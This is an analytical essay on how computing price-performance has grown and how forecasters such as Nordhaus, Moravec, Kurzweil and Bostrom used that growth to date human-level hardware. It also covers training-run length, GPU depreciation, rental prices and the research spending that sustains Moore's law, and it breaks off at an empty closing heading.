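| Period | Annual fall in the real cost of computing | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% (indistinguishable from zero) | over a century |
| 1945 to 1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
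| 1965 to 1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995 to 2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The most likely year for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. Before then, mechanical calculators had improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. A forecaster in 1940 with complete data on the previous ninety years would have concluded that computing hardly gets cheaper. The fast growth began well before the integrated circuit, so Moore's law can't have started it.

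Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used prices collected by John McCallum and found that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years on average. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, notes that growth in Sandberg and Bostrom's series also slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Nordhaus also took much of his performance data from McCallum. When Sandberg and Bostrom counted floating-point operations instead of instructions, a tenfold gain took 7.7 years, so changing the unit lengthened the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.3.

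In the 2002 version, Nordhaus also forecast the price of a computer as powerful as the human brain. He put the brain at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, about a million times the power of the best personal computer of the day. At 80 percent growth a year, a millionfold gain takes 23 or 24 years, and he expected a machine of that power to cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. But at that rate, a machine that cost $2,000 in 2025 would still cost about $6 in 2035 and would reach $1 in 2038. In the 2007 journal article, Nordhaus gave no dates and wrote only that computers were approaching the capacity of the brain.

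### Moravec's hundred million MIPS

Moravec's 1998 article is the best-known forecast built on such a curve. He estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS, assuming that it processes ten million-point images a second and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. He multiplied this by 100,000 to account for the brain's larger volume, which gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

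The factor of 100,000 is the least certain part of Moravec's estimate. In his 1988 book he had scaled by the number of neurons. The 1998 article puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons again would have given only 1 million MIPS and, if computing power doubles every 18 months, a date ten years earlier. By scaling with volume instead, Moravec in effect assumed that an average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computation as one in the retina, which a comparison of sizes doesn't establish.

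The estimate also depends on measuring people by what they do well, and "human-level computing power" has no meaning until the forecaster picks the task. Moravec put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS. On Nordhaus's scale, his estimate for the brain equals the computing power of about 10¹⁶ people doing sums with a pencil.

Moravec picked vision because engineers had thirty years of experience with it:

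| Computing power | What a vision program could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Simple real-time vision programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads | Long trips by the self-driving vehicle Navlab |
| 1,000 MIPS | Get a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
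| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that needed about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation. A computer a thousand times as fast would cut an hour to about four seconds if the program sped up in proportion. Moravec had no data beyond that, and a factor of 10,000 still separated his last example from the brain.

He thought the type of program changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that programmers had refined by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that automatic learning set those numbers better than people did. Programs for reading printed text, for instance, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS but could learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

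### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec also tested his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which played about as well as Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the result supported his estimate.

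This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. With a brain estimate of 10 million MIPS, the same match would imply an efficiency of about a third, and with an estimate of 10 billion, about one in three thousand. Someone could call either figure plausible too. The estimate would clearly have been wrong only if a computer had needed more than 100 million MIPS to match Kasparov.

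### Why $1,000, and why before 2030

Moravec argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he chose $1,000 as the price of the machine's "brain". Nordhaus's way of costing a computer suggests that this was far too strict. Before running costs, a $1,000 machine costs 10 cents an hour and a $100,000 machine costs $10 an hour, which is already competitive with many wages. By Moravec's own reasoning, the hardware could have made sense at $100,000, a price it would reach about ten years earlier if computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months.

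Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Personal computers in 1997 did a little over 100 MIPS and cost a few thousand dollars. Going from 100 MIPS for $3,000 to 100 million MIPS for $1,000 takes 21.5 doublings of computing power per dollar. At one doubling every 18 months, that would happen in 2029. At one doubling a year, which Moravec reported as the rate at the time, it would happen in 2018 or 2019. He described his forecast as an extrapolation of the present rate, but it fits the slower rate of the 1980s better.

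Moravec also answered engineers who thought chip progress was about to end. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experts had published many articles explaining why they couldn't get much smaller. Manufacturers got past those limits with solutions that already existed in research laboratories. He expected them to get past the limits that worried engineers in 1996 in the same way, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres.

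He thought existing techniques would last another decade and produce chips with over 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of what he needed. After that he counted on new switches that exploit the wave nature of electrons, which researchers had mostly demonstrated only at a few degrees above absolute zero. Chip makers' past success was a decent reason to expect some solution, but it didn't show that this one would work.

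### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched insects. Moravec replied that AI had not really had fifty years of growing computing power, since AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990 while computers in general improved a hundred-thousandfold.

Nordhaus's growth rates support the first half of this claim, since they compound to a factor of about 110,000 from 1960 to 1990. *Power and Presence*, a chapter of Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), addresses the second half by tracing the falling price of the machines that AI groups used. In the mid-1960s, these groups had $10 million supercomputers, paid for by the defence spending that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The typical price fell to $1 million in the 1970s and kept falling through the 1980s, but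 each cheaper machine was roughly as fast as the one before.

Besides money, Moravec blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. Once computer prices could hardly fall further, the gains in computing power reached individual programs, which had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. A later update, *AI's Sudden Boil*, gives 1,000 MIPS for 2000, about what ten yearly doublings from 1 MIPS produce.

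Results improved at the same time. In 1996 the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, so the same run at 1 MIPS would have taken nearly five years. Few researchers would occupy a shared machine for that long without knowing whether the program would finish.

Chess is Moravec's best evidence because it wasn't subject to the freeze in computing power. Computer companies gave chess programmers access to their largest machines for the publicity, and the programs' ratings rose steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. This looks a little like a controlled experiment in which one part of AI received more computing power and made more progress. But chess suits fast machines unusually well, since a program that searches more moves plays better. The comparison therefore shows that the freeze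 could have held back other fields, but not by how much.

The freeze in computing power weakens the sceptics' argument. If programs had the same computing power in 1990 as in 1960, their results from those thirty years are weak evidence of what programs can do with a million times more.

### How the forecast moved

Moravec's three forecasts become easier to compare after dividing each requirement by its budget:

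| Forecast | Requirement | Budget | MIPS needed per dollar | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 million MIPS | $1 million | 1 | 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $10,000 | 1,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | 100,000 | 2020s |

Between 1976 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold and his assumed budget fell a thousandfold, so he needed 100,000 times as much computing power per dollar. At his 1976 rate of a tenfold improvement every five years, that adds 25 years. Correcting the 1976 forecast for its low starting price and the price collapse that he wrongly expected adds another 15. Adding these 40 years to the forecast's original date of 1986 gives 2026, which is within his final range.

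Moravec's forecast date hardly moved between 1988 and 1998, even though he raised the computing power he required per dollar a hundredfold. With a doubling every 18 months, the date went from 2020 to 2029. It stayed within his earlier range because he no longer allowed for a doubling every two years, which would have given 2040.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom forecast that the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. These dates are much earlier than Moravec's, mainly because Moravec's were for a $1,000 machine. Bostrom added that AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to such supercomputers.

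Bostrom suggested that Moravec's figure was, if anything, too high, because the retina does a simple job that evolution has probably optimized well, and the rest of the brain is likely to be at least as wasteful. But a program can avoid that waste only if its designers know how to replace a thousand neurons with something simpler. If they have to imitate every neuron, they need the computing power given by the higher figure.

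More detailed models raise the requirement further. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail at 22.8 × 10¹² operations per second. He estimated that simulating the whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Scaling the project's figure to the 10¹¹ neurons in his original paper gives 2 × 10²⁰, so plausible estimates of the requirement covered at least five orders of magnitude. He also noted in the postscript that an IBM supercomputer had already passed the lowest estimate.

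### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's forecast reaches furthest. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 bought on 49 "famous" calculators and computers of the twentieth century. His points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. By his reading, the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

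He called integrated circuits the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He argued that each had taken over when its predecessor reached its limits, so the growth would continue after the end of Moore's law, which he expected by 2019.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil fitted a formula to *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

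*S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00)*

For 2023, the inner fraction is 3.4 and its power is 1.23, which gives 4.51. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 leaves an exponent of 16.0. The same calculation for other years gives:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10⁹·⁴ | 1.2 years |
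| 2023 | 10¹⁶·⁰ | 0.9 years |
| 2037 | 10²¹·¹ | 0.8 years |
| 2049 | 10²⁶·² | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil estimated that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. By the formula, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in 2023 and of ten billion brains in 2049, and one cent would buy that of one brain by 2037. All three dates match those he published.

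The curve is "double exponential" because the growth rate grows exponentially. This acceleration hardly affects the first date. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2026, only three years later than the curve projects. But it would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2066. The acceleration brings the second date forward by almost eighteen years, so projecting 2049 requires evidence that the trend will keep speeding up.

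Kurzweil offered a model to explain the acceleration. He assumed that computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to *V*. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then let the knowledge also grow in proportion to *N*, the resources that people devote to computing, which themselves grow exponentially at a rate *c*:

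*dW/dt = constant × N × V*

The solution is a double exponential with the same form as his fitted curve.

Kurzweil's model can produce a curve of the right shape, but it doesn't explain the one he fitted, because actual investment in computing grew much faster than that curve implies. In the fitted curve, *c* is 1.2 percent a year (the natural logarithm of 3.4, divided by 100). By Nordhaus's figures, computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000. Their share grew nearly 6 percent a year, and the total stock grew too. With *c* at 6 percent, the growth rate would double about every twelve years, compared with every 57 in Kurzweil's curve.

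The book's argument for a "singularity" in 2045, a transformation so rapid and deep that it changes human life irreversibly, uses another set of numbers. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. The formula gives a higher figure for 2032, about 10¹⁹, and a lower one for 2045, 10²⁴·⁴. Kurzweil multiplied the computing power per dollar by an expected trillion dollars of spending a year. Each year's new hardware then equals all human brains combined in the early 2030s and is a billion times more powerful than them in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why the transformation should come when new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human brains rather than when it equals them.

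### A bend or a break?

Critics often accuse Kurzweil of choosing convenient examples. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* criticizes him for leaving out the many technologies that did not follow his law, and readers who commented on the review named some, including aircraft speed, construction costs and drug discovery. Others replied that many technologies do tend to improve by a percentage of their previous level each year, and that Kurzweil never claimed any one exponential would last forever. The counterexamples are stronger evidence against a general law of accelerating technology than against the computing curve.

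The more serious problem with the computing curve is that there is little evidence for the bend. A straight line between the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 passes through about 160 calculations per second in 1950, while Kurzweil's curve passes through about 1. Mid-century machines therefore lie roughly two orders of magnitude below the line, and this gap makes the trend look double exponential.

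Nordhaus's data would produce a similar gap for a different reason. In his series, the cost of computing barely changes until 1944 and then falls fast. Price-performance rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 in Kurzweil's formula, and a thousandfold in Moravec's chart. Nordhaus started from Moravec's data but rechecked it because he found some of it inaccurate. His series shows a rise of perhaps tenfold over a longer period. He warns that his figures before 1945 may contain large errors, with estimates for the same machine differing by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size can't explain the disagreement.

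The distinction matters because a smooth bend suggests that growth will keep accelerating, and a single break during the war does not. After the break, the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula falls steadily from 2.2 years in 1950 to 1.5 in 1980 and 1.2 in 2000. In Nordhaus's data, it lengthens for three decades, to 3.2 years, then drops below one year after 1985. His data do show some acceleration, since the average growth rate is clearly higher after 1980 than before. But that acceleration comes from one jump, which is weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating for another fifty years.

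Kurzweil's succession of paradigms could accommodate this uneven history, because he expected growth to slow as each technology neared its limits. But a theory that allows for these slowdowns would no longer support using a smooth formula to predict a date.

### Hardware without software

All three forecasters accepted that speed alone would not make a computer intelligent. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that databases of brain research were doubling about as fast, so computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never used this growth to calculate when researchers would know enough. That would have required knowing how much scanning data it takes to understand a brain, which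 nobody knew. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, also disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

Bostrom argued that much of the brain's structure comes from learning, so researchers might need to copy only a starting layout and a few learning rules. He cited work on newborn ferrets in which experimenters rerouted visual signals into the brain's hearing area, which learned to process them. As "a wild guess", he thought neuroscience would supply the layout and rules in about fifteen years, by 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, would be adequate, saying it didn't scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers later used it to train far larger networks.

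Moravec relied more on steady progress in programs. He compared growing computing power to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, with hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover those peaks within fifty years, by about 2048. He expected home computers to have the necessary hardware about twenty years before that, so even he did not expect every human ability to follow at once. Bostrom was more cautious, and in 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

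## What cost and growth calculations assume about faster computers

Moravec and Kurzweil published the growth rates behind their forecasts, so anyone could dispute them. Many routine calculations depend on a similar but unstated rate. A laboratory assumes such a rate when it delays buying a computer, and so does a treasury when it projects tax revenue for 2055.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that a job would take *W* years on the best machine a laboratory can afford today, and that the performance its budget buys grows at a continuous rate *g*. If the laboratory waits *s* years before buying, it has the result after

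*s + W × e^(−g × s)* years

If a job would take *W* years on today's computers, and computer speed grows exponentially at a continuous rate *g* per year, delaying the start by a short time *s* shortens the run by about *g × W × s* years. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish only if *W* is longer than 1/*g*. In that case, the job finishes earliest after a delay of ln(*g × W*) ÷ *g* years, and it then takes 1/*g* years to run, regardless of *W*.

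In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out for a doubling every 18 months, which makes *g* 0.46 a year and 1/*g* 26 months. They called the delay "slacking", and a footnote admits that the paper took two days to write. The arithmetic is sound all the same:

| Length of the job on today's machine | Best delay | Running time afterwards | Total |
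|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | none | 20 months | 20 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 26 months | 38 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 26 months | 5.5 years |
| 100 years | 100 months | 26 months | 10.5 years |

Making the job ten times as long adds only five years, for the same reason that a tenfold error in a compute requirement changes a forecast so little.

Some astronomers took the joke as practical advice. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 work on modelling the interiors of stars, cites the result as a reason not to attempt any computation that would take more than 26 months with the technology of the time. The project it describes had built a special parallel computer, and processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since.

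The rule holds only if the laboratory buys once, can't move a half-finished job to a newer machine, and loses nothing by getting the answer later. It also requires the trend to continue. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same formula to physicists, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

If hardware stopped improving on the day the laboratory began to wait, and the laboratory stuck to its plan, the ten-year job would finish after 13.3 years. If the laboratory noticed the halt after one year and started computing, it would lose only that year. Waiting therefore carries fairly little risk for a long job. But chips arrive in generations, so a year without progress may mean that the trend has ended or just that the next chip is late.

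### The longest training run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) reverses the problem for an AI developer who has a budget and a deadline and wants as much training compute as possible by that deadline. Starting *L* years before the deadline gives an amount proportional to *L × e^(−g × L)*, which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. The longest run worth doing is therefore 1/*g* years, the same quantity the astronomers used to decide when to wait. A developer who starts earlier ends up with less compute than a rival who waits until then and uses better hardware.

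The result depends on what else improves during the wait:

| What improves | Combined growth rate per year | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The hardware rate corresponds to a doubling every 2.46 years. The rate for algorithms comes from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. Budgets grew much faster than either, at 1.03 a year, so their growth shortens the run most.

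That effect disappears if the developer can add chips during the run. The developer can then spend new money on new hardware as the money comes in, so there is no reason to delay the start for a larger budget, and the limit returns to 3.6 years. Better algorithms are harder to add because the training method is mostly fixed at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues published a calculation that combines mid-run upgrades with progress in algorithms and found a limit of 10.2 months.

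The deadline looks artificial, since developers can usually wait a little longer. The authors reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, and that the most compute-intensive model released in a given quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. Renting is a bigger problem for the model, because a developer that can rent any number of chips for any period should wait until just before the deadline and then rent a huge number briefly. In that case the formula no longer gives a sensible run length.

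Epoch AI estimates that price-performance in AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, which makes *g* 0.40 and the threshold for hardware alone 30 months. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent, gives thresholds from 39 down to 24 months. Someone deciding in a particular year faces more uncertainty than this range suggests, because growth has been uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 price-performance grew only 6 percent a year, which would put the threshold at 17 years. It then began to double yearly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending, which would put the threshold at 17 months.

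When the calculation includes algorithmic progress, the rate of hardware improvement has little effect on the limit. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that hardware improves 35 percent a year, which limits the length of a run to 8.6 months. Raising the hardware figure to 49 percent shortens the limit to 8 months, and setting it to zero lengthens it only to 11. If neither hardware nor algorithms improved and budgets stayed flat, there would be no limit, because a longer run would always provide more compute.

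*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study from a 2023 mentorship programme, checked the model against 95 training runs and found little sign that developers reason this way. The runs used chips that had come out 2.54 years earlier on average, and so got about half the performance per dollar they could have had. Researchers in an online community around EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, said that they couldn't predict hardware well enough to plan around it. Most runs are also shorter than the one or two years between chip generations, so a small delay usually brings no benefit.

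The longest training run in the data lasted six months. This rules out the tightest version of the limit (5.4 months with updated figures) but is consistent with all the others. A researcher at Epoch AI replied that developers mainly weigh further improvement of the model against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that about a year still looks like an upper bound. This is a reasonable defence of the number, but it abandons most of the original explanation, because if competition keeps runs well under a year anyway, their observed length is weak evidence of whether anyone expects better hardware.

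### What an old chip is worth

If new chips deliver 49 percent more output per dollar each year, the same output as a chip bought today will cost 67 percent as much in one year and about 14 percent as much in five. Companies that own data centres have to record this loss of value in their accounts as depreciation, an expense that spreads a server's price over its expected useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts.

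*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes how the large cloud companies have lengthened the lives they assume for their equipment over the past few years, from three or four years to five or six. Microsoft went from four years to six in its 2023 financial year, according to filings extracted by Hudson Labs, a financial research firm. Meta (2025) adopted 5.5 years for most of its servers and expected this to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Around the same time, Amazon instead cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, and recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it was retiring early.

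The investor Michael Burry claims that such long lives will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The 49 percent rate seems at first to support him, but the timing is more complicated:

| Age of the chip | Cost of the same performance in new chips | Value in the accounts, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 83% |
| 2 years | 45% | 67% |
| 3 years | 30% | 50% |
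| 4 years | 20% | 33% |
| 5 years | 14% | 17% |
| 6 years | 9% | 0% |

By the fifth year the two columns nearly match. The accounts overstate replacement value mostly in the second and third years, because they deduct the same amount each year even though the loss comes early. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reaches a similar conclusion about GPUs, the graphics processing units that do most AI computation. He thinks six years is not too long in itself, but company profits look better than they should because a GPU earns most of its money early.

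Old chips keep working. Zeoli reports that the big cloud companies retired three older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch, and that operators of two groups of research computers replaced fewer than 1 percent of their GPUs a year. Time since launch can overstate how long a chip was used, because a chip installed two years after launch served two years less. Rajgopal (2026) also points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough.

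Cooper defends the companies on other grounds. A useful life is the time that a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same server. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale price from the cost and spread the rest over those three years. Overoptimistic estimates eventually lead to losses that managers must explain. This defense answers the charge of fraud but leaves open what the chips will be worth, which depends on how fast better ones become available.

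### Why old chips became dearer

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, was the standard AI chip when the current boom began. SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of renting one on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It also sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market.

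The longer record in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists such a contract at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023. If the price had started in the middle of that range and fallen in step with 49 percent growth, it would have been about $1.10 in October 2025 and below $1 in March 2026. So the rental price fell more slowly than the rule predicts even before it began to rise. The comparison is rough, since the rental price also covers electricity and a place in a data centre, which don't get cheaper with the chips.

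In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, explained why the simple prediction failed. If Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, he said, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. But supply is limited, so what buyers who can't get a new chip will pay for an H100 depends on how much money they can make with it. Better AI models now let the same H100 produce more and better text than it could when GPT-4 was new. Patel had seen two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a total cost of about $1.40 an hour spread over five years.

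Algorithmic progress makes a long training run unattractive in one calculation, because the run is stuck with an old method, but it raises the value of an old chip in the other, because the chip can run newer models.

The waiting rule can still describe the shortage if *g* is the growth rate of the performance a buyer can actually get for a dollar. For someone renting an H100 between October 2025 and March 2026, that performance was falling, so *g* was negative, and waiting is never worthwhile when *g* is negative.

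How far prices have risen depends on the measure. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which mixes contracts with posted prices, stayed close to $2.80 throughout the winter while one-year contracts went up. Providers rarely change the posted price for immediate rental, and from February SemiAnalysis listed that capacity as sold out, so customers couldn't rent at the posted price. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions at $2.74 with a median advertised rate of $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz, which found that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and that rents had risen even for the A100, the previous generation.

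*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices by chip generation. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of chips on offer changes from month to month, which probably explains why the older group started out more expensive. The older group's 40 percent fall is smaller than the 56 percent that the 49 percent rate would predict.

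Purchase prices behave similarly. Epoch AI estimates that a new H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. To match the trend, the price would have had to fall to about $13,500. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100, yet buyers still spent about $600 million on H100s in the last quarter of the year. Average price-performance can therefore improve quickly while the price of any one model hardly changes. Forecasting what existing hardware will be worth requires an estimate of supply as well as the trend.

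### Computers in the growth of whole economies

Economists need to value computers too when they estimate how much of a country's growth comes from them. The usual method, growth accounting, divides the growth of output per hour of work into the effects of more equipment, a more skilled workforce, and a remainder called total factor productivity. The equipment effect of computers is

*computers' share of national income × growth of computing equipment per hour worked*

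Nobody can observe that share directly, because most firms own their computers and pay themselves no rent. Economists instead assume that a computer earns each year what it costs to own for that year. They calculate this cost much as Nordhaus did, by adding interest to the loss of value. If interest is 7 percent and the machine loses 33 percent of its value in a year, as 49 percent growth implies, $100 of computers must earn $40 a year. At the same interest rate, an office building that loses 3 percent of its value a year needs to earn only $10 for every $100.

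Hardware progress therefore raises computers' calculated contribution to growth in two ways. It lets firms install more computing power per worker, and it increases the weight given to that growth, which is computers' share of national income. Suppose that share is 2 percent and computing equipment per hour, measured by its performance, grows 30 percent a year. Computers then contribute 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot for an economy whose output per hour grows 2 percent a year. If computers stopped getting cheaper, both the income share and the growth rate of computing equipment would shrink.

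Cheaper computers also raise total factor productivity in the industries that make them, which produce more computing power from the same labour and materials. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, combined both channels for the United States. Growth in output per hour had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and they attributed roughly two thirds of that rise to using and producing information technology. This estimate depends on the price index, because if computers got cheaper as fast as Nordhaus found, firms had installed more computing power than the official statistics record.

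Bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office and the Social Security trustees base their long-run projections of productivity growth largely on its past average. That average includes whatever computers contributed, so carrying it forward assumes that computers, or something else, will keep contributing as much. This assumption is easy to overlook because official projections rarely start from computer hardware and may not mention computers at all.

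An error in this premise can also change a long-run forecast substantially. Output per hour doubles in 28 years if it grows 2.5 percent a year, but takes 47 years at 1.5 percent. US productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, so a projection based on growth in the late 1990s would have been far too optimistic. A long average is safer than a short one, though it would be just as slow to reflect a genuine acceleration. A projection can also be right about total growth for the wrong reason, if some other technology takes over when computers contribute less.

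### Who pays for the trend

The calculations so far have taken *g* as given. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort needed to sustain it. They converted the semiconductor industry's research spending into an equivalent number of researchers by dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. To keep chip density doubling every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by almost 7 percent a year, or by half every decade.

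The factor of 18 is approximate, since a chip company's research budget also pays for work unrelated to density. But an error of two or three either way wouldn't change the conclusion. The steady line on Moore's chart came from a rapidly growing effort, so anyone who extends the line is assuming that the effort will keep growing.

If research effort stopped growing, growth in chip density would slow gradually, because in the model that Bloom and colleagues use, progress gets harder as chips get denser. With their figures for chips, the growth rate would halve after about 15 years. In forecasts of the kind Moravec and Kurzweil made, this slowdown would barely matter five years ahead but would cause large errors forty years ahead.

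Chip factories have also become more expensive. According to a rule of thumb from Arthur Rock, who helped finance Intel, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, or grows 19 percent a year. A leading factory now costs on the order of $20 billion. More expensive factories can still make cheaper transistors if each factory produces enough of them, but then the market has to grow at a similar pace, or fewer companies can afford to stay in it. The market did grow, but companies also dropped out. More than twenty made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still did by the mid-2020s.

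The industry also coordinated its progress. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and test equipment at about the same time, and a supplier that is ready early doesn't get paid until the others catch up. From the early 1990s, US chip makers published a shared roadmap that set out, up to fifteen years ahead, what each part of the process would have to achieve and by when. An international version followed at the end of the decade and ran until 2016. Part of the regularity of Moore's law therefore came from companies trying to meet a shared schedule.

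Someone who trusts the trend could reasonably reply that rising research spending is part of how the trend works, so listing it as a separate assumption counts the same thing twice. Companies spend because they expect progress, and they expect it because earlier rounds of spending paid off. A chip maker that believes its rivals will keep to the schedule has to keep to it as well or lose its customers. Spending in 2026 fits this reply well. Singh reports in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms* that capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could reach $760 billion that year, about 85 percent more than in 2025. The four also had some $2.3 trillion in equipment orders, leases and other commitments not yet on their balance sheets.

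The reply explains why spending rises while everyone is confident, but not where the next eighteenfold increase would come from. A trend that rests on shared confidence could also weaken when that confidence does. AI forecasters handle this in different ways, and some explicitly cap what a developer can spend in their forecasts.

Expected progress hasn't discouraged the spending that pays for it, because buyers who wait for better chips give up the income they could earn in the meantime. In 2026, putting off buying a $26,000 H100 for a year would save about $8,600 if its price followed the 49 percent trend, but the buyer would miss out on about $20,600 from renting it out at $2.35 an hour, before running costs.

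## 2004 to 2026: slower chips, larger budgets, and how the old hardware forecasts turned out

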